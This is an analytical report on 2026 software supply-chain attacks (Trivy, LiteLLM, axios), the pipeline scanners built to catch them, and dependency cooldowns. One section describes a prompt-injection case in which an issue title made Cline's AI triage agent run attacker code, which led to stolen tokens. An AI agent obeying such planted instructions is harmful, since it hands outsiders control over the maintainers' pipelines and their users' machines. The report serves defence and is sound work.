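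A typical GitHub workflow consists largely of ready-made steps called actions. A workflow names an action by its repository and version, for example `scan-action@v2`. The version is a Git tag, a label on a commit, and anyone who can write to the repository can normally move the label to a different commit. PyPI, by contrast, doesn't let a publisher replace the files of an existing release. If an attacker moves `v2`, every workflow that names it will run the attacker's code at its next build, even though the workflow file hasn't changed. PyPI recommends naming actions by commit hash instead of by tag.

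Many workflows start when someone opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Almost anyone with a GitHub account can open one on a public repository. With the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub withholds the project's secrets when the change comes from an outsider's copy of the repository. The `pull_request_target` trigger makes those secrets available, because maintainers use it for chores such as labelling pull requests. This is dangerous if the workflow also fetches and runs the outsider's code, and PyPI advises projects to avoid the trigger.

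An outsider can also attack through the text of a pull request. If a workflow inserts the title into a shell command, GitHub fills in the title before the shell reads the line, so part of the title can run as a command. Passing the title to the command in an environment variable prevents this.

The damage depends on which token the attacker finds. Maintainers sometimes store a personal access token instead of using GitHub's short-lived job token, and a personal token can act for its owner across many repositories for months. If a project needs the token only to add labels, but the token can also push code and publish releases, an attacker can hijack the project's releases through a flaw in the labelling workflow.

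### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, checks container images and packages for known vulnerabilities. Many teams run it through `trivy-action`, a ready-made GitHub step. According to Akamai, attackers exploited a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy's own repository around the end of February 2026 and stole a personal access token.

Aqua rotated some of its credentials afterwards but left the attackers a way back in. This mistake is easy to make because a company may not know every key an intruder saw. If one stolen key can still read the place where the company stores new keys, the intruder can collect the replacements.

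On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to point 76 of the action's 77 version tags to malicious code. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives the count as 75 of 76. By either count, almost every team that referenced the action by version tag was exposed. The group also used Aqua's service account to publish a malicious release of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4, on GitHub and in Docker registries.

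LiteLLM probably received the malicious Trivy release, not the altered GitHub action. Boost Security connects the theft to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a different CI/CD service, where moving a GitHub action's tags should have had no effect. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains that the pipeline ran Trivy without pinning its version and that the malware took LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token from the runner.

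On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. Both versions stole credentials from the machines that ran them. The token let its holder upload any file directly to PyPI, so the attackers didn't have to get a change past LiteLLM's reviewers.

A vulnerability scanner needs to read the files it examines, but it doesn't need permission to publish them. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate job without the PyPI token, the malicious scanner would have found little except source code that was already public. Pinning Trivy to an earlier version would also have kept the malicious release out. Teams can easily overlook security tools when pinning versions, because they have a good reason to want the newest scanner and tend to think of it as part of the defence.

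According to LiteLLM, pinned dependencies in its official Docker image also protected the people who ran that image from the March attack.

### How long the March releases were online

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Thirteen people reported the package, the first of them 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined it 1 hour 12 minutes after that first report and gives the total exposure as 2 hours 32 minutes. Attackers also injected malware into `telnyx`, another package that PyPI links to the Trivy theft, and the malware stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

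LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says instead that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. HackerNoon roughly agrees, putting the quarantine at about 11:25 UTC. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine at about 13:38, which would make the exposure three hours. None of these accounts explains the difference.

PyPI's figure is probably right, or close to it. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and by its timeline nobody had reported the package after 40 minutes. The download count also doesn't fit the shorter period. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions together would get about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, far fewer than the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions.

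A team that checked old build logs for only the first 40 minutes would clear a build from 12:30, when the malicious version was still available according to PyPI. SOCRadar's cautious audit period runs from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

PyPI used the same numbers to estimate how many installs were unpinned. People typically install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute, which comes to about 258,000 installs over 152 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000 of them, or 46%, and PyPI gives the share as 40–50%. Hardly anyone could have deliberately pinned a version that was minutes old, so most installs of the malicious versions must have come from systems that took the newest version available.

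The estimate is rough. Snyk puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day, which would lower the share to about a third. The count also includes mirrors and scanners that fetch every new release. But even at a third, an attacker who can publish one release of a popular package would reach a large part of its users before anyone has time to react. PyPI therefore recommends cooldowns as well as pinning.

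In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK tried to identify the victims from stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says only that the LiteLLM releases "may have exposed" the credentials of the 2,500 organisations. paddo (2026), in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, reports that the data covered about 434,000 build pipelines.

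The figure of 434,000 pipelines is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads. Copies from company mirrors might explain part of the gap. The figure may also refer to files that the attackers collected, since one pipeline can yield many files. The figure of 2,500 organisations seems safer to use, though having a credential in the stolen data doesn't mean that anyone used it.

### The October compromise

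LiteLLM introduced a new release pipeline on 30 March, with isolated environments and stricter pre-release checks. It also replaced its stored PyPI token with Trusted Publishing. Less than seven months later, an attacker used the company's pipeline to publish a malicious version.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the second attack to a key leaked on 27 May, when someone committed a configuration file containing the master key for LiteLLM's Agent Platform to a public repository. The platform ran AI agents that wrote code and opened pull requests. LiteLLM noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

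The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform and found the GitHub token that the agents used for their pull requests. This unrestricted token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attacker had the owner's access to every repository. GitHub didn't ask for a second login factor before sensitive changes, because it treats tokens of this type as having already passed that check.

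That evening the attacker added commits to temporary branches of two repositories, which started workflows that sent out the secrets they could access. Within about two minutes, the attacker had the tokens of two engineers who could maintain the code. The attacker then deleted the records of both runs, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

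On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM's source from a different repository. The attacker first submitted the change as an ordinary proposal, which failed because the project allowed very few people to approve such changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and make the change directly. The new source was `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the genuine `BerriAI/litellm` only by a hyphen.

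LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could release fixes more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

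LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC, and malicious container images followed six minutes later. The pipeline had built and signed the images in the usual way, so checking their signatures couldn't show that the source code had come from the wrong repository. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23.

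The container images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its Docker registry. Docker tags can be moved too, and the attacker's release had taken over `latest` and `main-stable` as well as its own version tag, so a team that pulled the stable image could have received the malicious one.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
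| How the attacker published | A PyPI token stolen through Trivy | LiteLLM's release pipeline |
| Upload to first known report | 1 h 19 min | About 26 min |
| Upload to quarantine on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | About 1 h 44 min |
| Downloads | Over 119,000, by PyPI's count | About 49,000, by Wiz's count |
| Official container images | Clean | Malicious |

The malware ran from a startup hook and again stole credentials. The security company Wiz found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that this fits a known crime in which thieves run AI services at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by then. Australian police have charged two men over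 the March campaign, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

### Why the March hardening was not enough

In March, the attackers stole a publishing token and bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline. Trusted Publishing is a reasonable defense against this, but PyPI then accepts whatever the approved pipeline produces. The October attacker changed what the pipeline built, so they didn't need to steal a PyPI token.

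LiteLLM's later account suggests that the several security controls the attacker had to defeat were much less independent than LiteLLM said on the day of the attack. Branch protection, the choice of source repository and the approval rule were all GitHub settings that one owner's token could change. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have relaxed or removed the approval rule even if LiteLLM had kept it strict. LiteLLM thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log.

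The strict rule might have helped by forcing the attacker to make one more conspicuous change. But the attacker had already overridden branch protection, starting at 10:08 UTC (about 3 a.m. in California), an hour and a half before the release, and LiteLLM doesn't seem to have reacted until after the outside report. A log entry of this kind would have to trigger an automatic block on releases, or wake someone up, to be much use against an attack this fast.

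Revoking the leaked key in May would have been the simplest remedy. Wang says the incident strongly illustrates the risk of not rotating a key that may have leaked, and LiteLLM responded by revoking every token for its internal systems and vendors. Aqua's incomplete rotation had led to the first compromise, so LiteLLM was harmed twice in one year by a credential that someone knew was at risk. After a leak, a team should probably test that each old key no longer works, since a list of keys to revoke doesn't confirm that they were revoked.

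### AI agents inside the pipeline

The Agent Platform held a powerful token because its agents did development work. In May, LiteLLM published a post about a background agent built to handle 30% of its backlog. Other projects run agents inside their GitHub workflows to sort new issues (bug reports or requests), review pull requests or attempt repairs.

Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, and if a new issue automatically starts an AI agent in the build pipeline, the issue's author has in effect written part of the agent's prompt. Passing the issue title in an environment variable stops the shell from running it as a command, but the agent still has to read the title to do its work, and the model may follow an instruction in it. If the agent can run commands, the issue's author then has a way to run commands on the runner.

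The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, used Claude to sort issues. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in an issue's title could make the sorting agent run an attacker's code. The sorting workflow had no publishing token, but it shared a cache of stored files with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker could therefore plant files in the cache, wait for the release workflow to use them, and steal its tokens.

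Soon after Khan published the findings, Cline removed the sorting workflow and tried to revoke the exposed tokens, but it missed one. Eight days after publication, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm. This version installed OpenClaw on users' machines and stayed available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so this did less harm than a credential stealer would have, but the attacker could have installed one instead.

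Limiting what the agent can do if it obeys a malicious instruction is safer than filtering out suspicious issues, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in too many ways for a filter to catch reliably. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and add labels, which it can do without a shell, stored secrets or a cache shared with release workflows. A maintainer can also start the agent by hand after reading the issue, though this gives up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

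An agent that writes code is harder to confine because it needs more access. It normally pushes a branch to open a pull request, and the October attacker stole the engineers' tokens by pushing branches that started workflows. A token limited to one repository would have kept the attacker out of the others, but LiteLLM would also have had to keep its secrets away from workflows that run on unreviewed branches.

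## How pipeline scanners find injected dependencies

Restricting a pipeline's tokens limits what malware can steal once it runs. A pipeline can also try to detect a malicious package before running it, but many scanners aren't designed to do this. A vulnerability scanner looks for known mistakes in genuine code by checking whether the team uses a version that a database lists as affected. New malware has no database entry because nobody has reported it yet, so a scanner has to examine the package itself or notice that something about it has changed.

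A pipeline can run up to six checks, usually starting with the quick ones that only compare names and versions. The March 2026 compromise of axios is a good test of these checks because the attacker changed very little in the package that people thought they were installing.

### The axios compromise

Axios is a JavaScript package for making web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. An attacker posing as a company founder invited the package's lead maintainer to a video meeting and persuaded them to install a supposed update that was actually a remote access trojan. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's timeline. The attacker used the stolen npm credentials to publish axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and 0.30.4 at about 01:00. npm removed both at 03:15.

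Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared axios 1.14.1 with the genuine 1.14.0 and found all 85 source files identical. Only `package.json`, the file that lists a package's dependencies, had changed. It now listed a lookalike of the genuine `crypto-js`, called `plain-crypto-js`, which no axios code used. This version was therefore an injected release whose only purpose was to bring in an injected dependency.

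npm runs a package's installation script automatically. According to Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, the script in `plain-crypto-js` downloaded a trojan for macOS, Windows or Linux. It then deleted itself and replaced its own `package.json` with a clean copy. UNU's *when trust becomes a weapon the axios npm supply chain attack* warns that neither npm's audit command nor a look through the installed folder would reveal the attack afterwards. A scanner has to examine the archive from the registry, preferably before anyone installs it.

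VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers.

### Comparing the dependency tree with the approved one

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in the dependency tree, including packages that only other packages require. In the first check, the pipeline resolves the team's current requirements into a dependency tree, compares it with the last lock file the team approved, and lists the new, missing and changed packages.

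For axios, the list would have had two lines: an ordinary-looking update from 1.14.0 to 1.14.1, and a package called `plain-crypto-js` that the team had never used. The second line should have worried a reviewer, because genuine axios has only three dependencies and a patch release wouldn't normally add a fourth.

The pipeline has to work out the dependency tree from the registry's package metadata, without installing the packages. StepSecurity observed the malware contacting the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command, before npm had finished resolving the dependencies. A pipeline that installs first and compares dependencies afterwards would have found the new package only after the machine was infected.

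In a project without a lock file, the version requirement determined whether npm could install the malware. Tafani-Dereeper explains that `^1.13.6` allows any later 1.x release, so npm could have chosen 1.14.1, while `~1.13.4` allows only 1.13 releases. SANS says organisations were protected if their lock files pinned axios or their pipelines blocked installation scripts.

Comparing dependency trees is much less useful when the malware is inside a package the team already uses. The comparison then shows a new version number and hash, as it would for a legitimate update, and a team that approves dozens of updates a week will probably approve this one. A lock file also has to contain hashes, but according to PyPI, `pip freeze`, which many Python developers use to create one, records only names and versions.

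### Matching versions against advisories

Next, the pipeline looks up each package name and version in a database such as OSV, which collects advisories for many registries and lists the versions each advisory affects. The database returns the matching advisories, often with a severity score and the version that fixes the problem.

This works well for vulnerabilities, which remain in old versions for as long as people use them. Advisory databases also list malware. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the company published more than 6,500 advisories for malicious npm packages in the year ending May 2026. But a malicious package is listed only after someone has found it. By the axios maintainer's timeline, the first outside detections came at around 01:00 UTC, so a pipeline that installed version 1.14.1 half an hour earlier could have searched every public database without finding a warning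 about it.

Advisory matching is still useful after an attack. A build that passed on Monday may match an advisory published on Tuesday, so the pipeline should repeat the lookup for past builds. Saved lock files show which builds contained the malicious version, even if the malware has removed its traces from the machine.

### Comparing the package with its source

A published package can differ from its public source code because a registry accepts whatever an authorised person uploads. To check for this, the pipeline downloads the package's archive and the source code at the matching Git tag, then lists files that exist only in the archive or differ from the source.

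Sometimes the comparison fails immediately because the tag doesn't exist. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) reports that the axios repository had no tag for the malicious version. Willison (2026) suggests treating a package release without a matching GitHub release as a warning sign. The check takes a single request, and it would have flagged the malicious axios version even though none of the code had changed.

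The method also suits attacks like the March compromise of LiteLLM. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, notes that LiteLLM's source on GitHub was clean the entire time. Reviewing the repository alone would have found nothing, but comparing it with the published wheel would have shown the extra code.

Legitimate packages also differ from their source. Some projects never tag their releases, and many compile code or generate files just before publishing. A team therefore has to learn which differences are normal for each important package, which is practical for a few dozen packages but hard for thousands.

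The check passes if the attacker has changed the source repository, because the package still matches its source. The comparison also depends on using the right repository. In October, LiteLLM's pipeline built a release from a repository whose owner's name differed from the genuine owner's by a hyphen. Comparing that release with the genuine repository should have exposed the problem, provided the checker used an address the team had recorded earlier rather than one taken from the new release.

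### Static rules

A static scanner reads the archive without running it and reports every match for its rules. Typical rules match new installation scripts or startup hooks, strings encoded to make them unreadable, and code that reads credentials and then contacts a server. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, can trace a value through the code from where a program reads it to where the program sends it off the machine.

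Socket's automated scanner flagged `plain-crypto-js` at 00:05:41 UTC, about six and a half minutes after the attacker published its malicious version and 16 minutes before axios 1.14.1 was published. The package had an installation script and hid 18 strings, including the server's address, behind two layers of encoding. The encoding concealed what the script would do, but it was also a warning sign because legitimate packages have little reason to hide such things. Axios itself contained no malicious code, so a scanner also had to check any dependencies the new release added.

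Malicious packages are hard to detect mainly because legitimate packages use the same functions. For example, a function that starts a build tool can also start a trojan. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between capability and intent. Scanners that flag every sensitive function find most malware but also flag many harmless packages, while those that require strong evidence miss attacks. Tools that read only code files could not detect 21% of the malware in the paper's sample because the attack was elsewhere, such as in `package.json`.

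Datadog Security Labs acknowledges that GuardDog and similar tools work only when someone has written a rule for the particular signs an attacker leaves. Attackers can also rewrite malware so that it looks different but does the same thing. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) automatically rewrote known malicious Python packages in this way. Their best detector, a statistical model that counts suspicious features, caught 95% of the originals but only 24% of the rewritten versions. After they added rewritten examples to its training data, it caught 87%.

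So far, most attackers haven't needed to disguise their code. Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80% of the npm malware they examined. In a live test by Montaruli and colleagues, only 26% of the malicious packages their detectors found used any of the disguises the team had studied. Static rules are therefore probably more useful now than the rewriting experiment suggests, though that could change quickly if more registries and companies began to rely on them.

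### Running the package in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated machine where the pipeline can install and run a package while logging which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. A person or a set of rules then compares the log with what such a package ought to do. Encoded strings are less of an obstacle in a sandbox, because the malware has to decode a server's address before contacting it.

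The axios malware would have been easy to catch this way, because a package for making web requests has no reason to contact an unknown server while npm is installing it. *Behind the Scenes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that StepSecurity's monitoring tool recorded the malware's connection to such a server on real GitHub runners. Tafani-Dereeper found that a bug made the Linux trojan crash in containers, but only after it had sent the attacker a list of the user's files. A container-based sandbox would therefore still have recorded the download and the first message.

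A sandbox can reveal only what a package does during the test, and some malware stays inactive then. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported this behavior in packages found on PyPI. The sandbox must also contain nothing worth stealing. When a Claude model published a malicious package during a cybersecurity test in July, a security company's scanner ran it and exposed working credentials.

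### Asking a language model to review the change

A language model can read the difference between two releases and judge whether the change makes sense. Joe Desimone, a researcher at the security company Elastic, built such a reviewer on a Friday afternoon, three days before the axios attack. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes its steps:

1. It watches PyPI and npm for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages.
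2. It downloads the old and new archives without installing them.
3. It lists what changed.
4. It gives the list to a model, with a prompt describing common signs of an attack, and asks for a verdict of malicious or benign.
5. It sends a chat message if the verdict is malicious.

The tool ran over the weekend without a false alarm and then flagged axios 0.30.4. Elastic had filed a security advisory with the project by 01:50 UTC, less than an hour after the release, according to Elastic Security Labs' *axios one rat to rule them all*. Desimone had run the model in read-only mode, which is sensible because it reads text that an attacker may have written.

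One weekend is a very small test. Desimone had written the prompt using another malicious release from the same week, had told the model to report only cases it was highly confident about, and acknowledges that the result might not generalise. But StepSecurity's reviewer, which also uses AI, independently rejected axios. Sharma lists some of the signs it found: a dependency that no code imported, version numbers that disagreed, and a missing changelog entry. None of these is malicious in itself, and a fixed rule for any one of them would probably flag many careless but honest releases, but a model can assess them together.

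How a developer sets up an AI reviewer greatly affects how much malware it catches. Guo and colleagues tested two reviewers that used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI assessed the code alone, then critiqued its own conclusions. It caught 44% of the malware, partly because the critique led it to reverse correct answers. IntelGuard first retrieved similar cases from a collection of more than 8,000 threat reports and caught 94%. Newer models would probably do better in either setup, but a reviewer can still miss an attack if it reads only part of a package, and SocketAI read at most 20 files from each.

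### Agent Framework 1.26.1 in each check

Suppose the support company had run all six checks on Agent Framework 1.26.1, the first of the two malicious releases of 17 November 2026. The facts below come from Read, but the result given for each check is an inference.

| Check | What it would have found | Could it have flagged the release while it was online? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-file comparison | One new version and hash, with no new package | Only as an update awaiting approval |
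| Advisory matching | Probably nothing | Probably not |
| Source comparison | No matching tag, and a startup file missing from the main branch | Yes |
| Static rules | A new `.pth` startup hook, and code that collects credentials and sends them out | Yes, if the rules cover Python startup hooks |
| Sandbox | Nothing while pip unpacks the wheel; credential reads and a web request at the next Python start | Yes, if the test starts Python again after installing |
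| Language-model review | A new module presented as telemetry that reads passwords and keys | Probably |

The lock-file comparison gives a weaker warning here than for axios because the attacker added no dependency. A careful reviewer might still have noticed that the core package's version had not changed along with the compromised package's.

Advisories came too late to stop an infected build. Read's report appeared at 22:03 UTC, after PyPI had removed both versions. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) followed about an hour later. Both reports would have helped the company find infected builds the same evening.

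Comparing the release with its source looks like the strongest check here, because it doesn't require judging what the code does. The attacker named the malicious files and functions to look like ordinary usage reporting, which might have helped them get past a hurried human reviewer and perhaps a model, but the missing tag would have been suspicious whatever the files contained.

A sandbox designed around npm attacks could have passed the release if it installed the package, detected no installation script running, and stopped before Python started again.

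### How well detectors perform

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of malicious packages it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages it flags. A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all packages are harmless.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Montaruli and colleagues examined 91,949 releases as they appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025, and 216 of them were malicious. They also tested their detector on 1,596 releases of the 584 Python packages that a large software company used. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that its developers tested on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over 39 days.

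| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, npm collection | GuardDog, static rules | 97.0% | 89.9% | About 180 in total |
| Same | Packj, sandbox tracing | 56.8% | 95.5% | 4,656 in total |
| Same | SocketAI, language model | 98.2% | 44.4% | About 50 in total |
| Same | IntelGuard, language model with retrieved cases | 98.2% | 93.8% | 108 in total |
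| Montaruli and colleagues, live PyPI | Statistical model, 0.1% false-positive rate | 53.2% | 42.6% | 2.2 a day |
| Same | Statistical model, 1% false-positive rate | 18.7% | 83.3% | 21 a day |
| Same | Statistical model, 10% false-positive rate | 2.1% | 90.7% | 247 a day |
| Montaruli and colleagues, one company's packages | Statistical model, at the 10% setting | No attacks occurred | No attacks occurred | 1.2 a day |
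| *MalGuard*, live PyPI | Statistical model | 78.5% | Unknown | 0.8 a day |

The high precision figures in the npm test depend on an unrealistic mix, since almost half the packages were malicious, compared with about one release in 430 in the live PyPI sample. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless npm packages. At that rate, with PyPI's roughly 2,500 releases a day, it would raise about 37 false alarms daily while catching five or six malicious releases, a precision of about 13%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic because Guo and colleagues chose popular packages, which tend to cause more false alarms than random ones.

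GuardDog's recall may also be overstated. The researchers used GuardDog and a second scanner to find the suspicious places in each package, and then had experts judge only those places. Malware that neither scanner noticed may therefore have been left out of the collection.

GuardDog did far worse on Python packages. When Montaruli and colleagues limited it to a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 6.6% of the malware in a standard collection. That strict limit explains part of the gap, since GuardDog's default settings had wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless npm packages. Malicious npm packages are probably also easier for GuardDog to catch. Some 82% of them declared an installation script, and two of GuardDog's 22 rules, one of them for such scripts, accounted for over 90% of its detections. Python malware is less concentrated in installation scripts. Of the 92 malicious packages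 that Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate, only 35 had their malicious code there. Teams that build Python agents are therefore unlikely to see results as good as those for npm.

Detectors also tend to perform better in the laboratory than on new packages. At a 1% false-positive rate, Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught 95% of malware in the standard collection but only 69% in an 80-day live test. Guo and colleagues found that one older detector's recall fell from 87% on 2021 malware to 39% on 2023 malware. They attribute this to attackers writing simpler code, which looks more like the code in ordinary packages.

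False alarms are the main constraint on malware scanning at a registry. PyPI introduced scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many. Its maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that existing PyPI detectors have false-positive rates of 15–30%, resulting in over 4,000 false alerts a week. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, Montaruli and colleagues' detector would produce few enough alerts for the maintainers to review, but it misses more than half the malware.

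The support company has a much easier task because it needs to check only the packages it uses. At a setting that would give PyPI 247 false alarms a day, the large software company had slightly more than one a day. A company can therefore accept a much more sensitive detector than a registry can. However, no attack occurred during that trial, so it did not measure how well the detector catches them.

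Running several detectors helps only a little if one of them is already good. The best combination in the npm test reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for IntelGuard alone. Guo and colleagues warn that adding a tool with many false alarms can make the overall result worse. The tests examined packages one at a time, and much of the npm malware was in lookalikes that reused the same code. None of the tests gives separate results for malicious releases of genuine packages, where the previous clean version is available for comparison.

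### Cooldowns

A cooldown gives other people time to detect a malicious release before a team installs it. The installer checks when each version reached the registry and takes the newest one that is old enough. With a three-day rule, pip would have ignored both malicious Agent Framework releases on 17 November and installed 1.26.0, which was five days old.

Most recent attacks on popular packages lasted much less than three days. The malicious axios releases were online for about three hours, and those of LiteLLM and Agent Framework for less. The registries had removed all of them before a three-day waiting rule would have allowed them. Waiting also makes advisory matching far more useful, because it gives advisories time to cover new malware.

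Reviews of past attacks support cooldowns. GitHub examined 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concluded that a cooldown could have kept out most of the malicious versions that registries quickly removed. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites an earlier review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Both reviews probably make cooldowns look somewhat more effective than they are, because they include only attacks that somebody discovered.

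GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against malware that stays dormant for weeks, a compromised build system, or sabotage by a maintainer. Some of November's malicious GGUF models had been online for four or five days when a researcher's scan found them, so a three-day cooldown would not have been enough to block them.

GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, proposes new dependency versions as pull requests. Since July 2025 it has offered a cooldown, which is a delay between a version's release and the pull request, and it now waits at least three days by default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, up to the end of April 2026. Only 135 had adopted a cooldown, most often of seven days. A security tool's warning often prompted adoption,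 which suggests that defaults and reminders matter more than developers' own research.

Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes, not the packages pip fetches in a build without a lock file. PyPI therefore recommends setting the delay machine-wide in pip or uv (another Python installer), so that it also covers packages people install by hand.

### If everyone waits

The main objection to cooldowns is that someone has to install each new release first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that cooldowns protect careful teams at the expense of people who never configured one, who install the malware and discover it for everyone else. He argues that if all users waited three days, the attack would just start three days later.

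A common reply is that scanners can examine a release without being compromised by it. Desimone's tool never installed axios, and Socket flagged `plain-crypto-js` before the malicious axios releases existed. Both would have worked just as well if every user had waited to install new releases. Willison (2025) quotes Woodruff's view that such cooldowns are effective in practice, even though they won't stop every attacker.

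The reply is good but incomplete, because infected machines did help defenders. When Desimone contacted Elastic's security team about axios, the team was already investigating an alert from a computer that had installed it. StepSecurity confirmed its own finding from connections on infected runners. According to Mozilla.ai's account of the March LiteLLM attack, people noticed it only because a bug in the malware crashed a machine. If everyone used cooldowns, defenders would lose some of these signals, and discovery would probably take longer. People who waited would still be safe unless it took more than three days.

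Paterson proposes moving the delay to the registry. Each new release would wait in a queue for a few days, during which scanners and volunteers could examine it and the project's maintainers would receive a notice. Debian already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect everyone, including people who have never heard of cooldowns, and the notice would warn a maintainer whose account had been stolen. The queue seems the better design, but a team can't introduce one alone, whereas it can set a cooldown immediately.

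Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting to install a new release gains time but doesn't make the release trustworthy. Sonatype sells a product that blocks suspicious releases, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is fair because an old release is safer only if someone has examined it since it was published. Fewer people examine an obscure package, so a team should rely less on its age.

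### Urgent fixes

A cooldown can also delay a fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. To avoid this, Dependabot and a similar tool called Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default. A developer can also turn off the cooldown for a single installation and name the exact version needed, leaving it in place for everything else.

The exemption works only if the tool can identify a release as a security fix. Hugging Face's March fix for Transformers had no CVE entry for 81 days, so a tool that relied on CVEs would have treated it as an ordinary update. Even then, a three-day rule would have delayed the fix by only three days. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examined Java packages, found that most of the delay in adopting fixes comes before anyone opens a pull request or an issue about the update.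 For a team that updates once a month, a short cooldown adds little to its existing delay.

Skipping the delay brings back the original risk, since an attacker could publish malware as an urgent fix. Participants raised this problem in a public call that StepSecurity held after the axios attack. A team in a hurry can still compare the fix with its source, scan it and have a model review the change. In Guo and colleagues' test, GuardDog took under three seconds per package, and the slowest language-model reviewer took about two and a half minutes.

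## How scanners inspect model files

Package scanners mostly read source code, but a model file is mostly numbers, and any code in it is usually pickle instructions. Security companies and researchers have therefore built separate scanners for models. Nearly all of these look for code that would run when someone loads or uses the model, not for backdoors in the weights.

### Listing a file's imports

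A static scanner reads a model file without loading it, in roughly these steps:

1. It finds the pickle data, which may be inside an archive with other files.
2. It reads the pickle instructions in order but doesn't carry them out.
3. It notes the name of every function or class that the file would import.
4. It compares those names with a list and reports the result.

PickleScan uses a denylist of dangerous functions, such as those that run system commands. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes it as the leading open-source tool for scanning pickle-based models, and Hugging Face uses it in its own scanning. Protect AI's ModelScan works in much the same way but also checks Keras and TensorFlow files for unsafe layers and operations.

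A scanner that relies on a denylist passes any pickle file whose imports are not on the list. It would correctly pass a file that imports only Python's `print` function to print "hello", but it would also pass a file that imports a harmful function nobody has thought to list. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, an effective denylist would have to cover dangerous functions in virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

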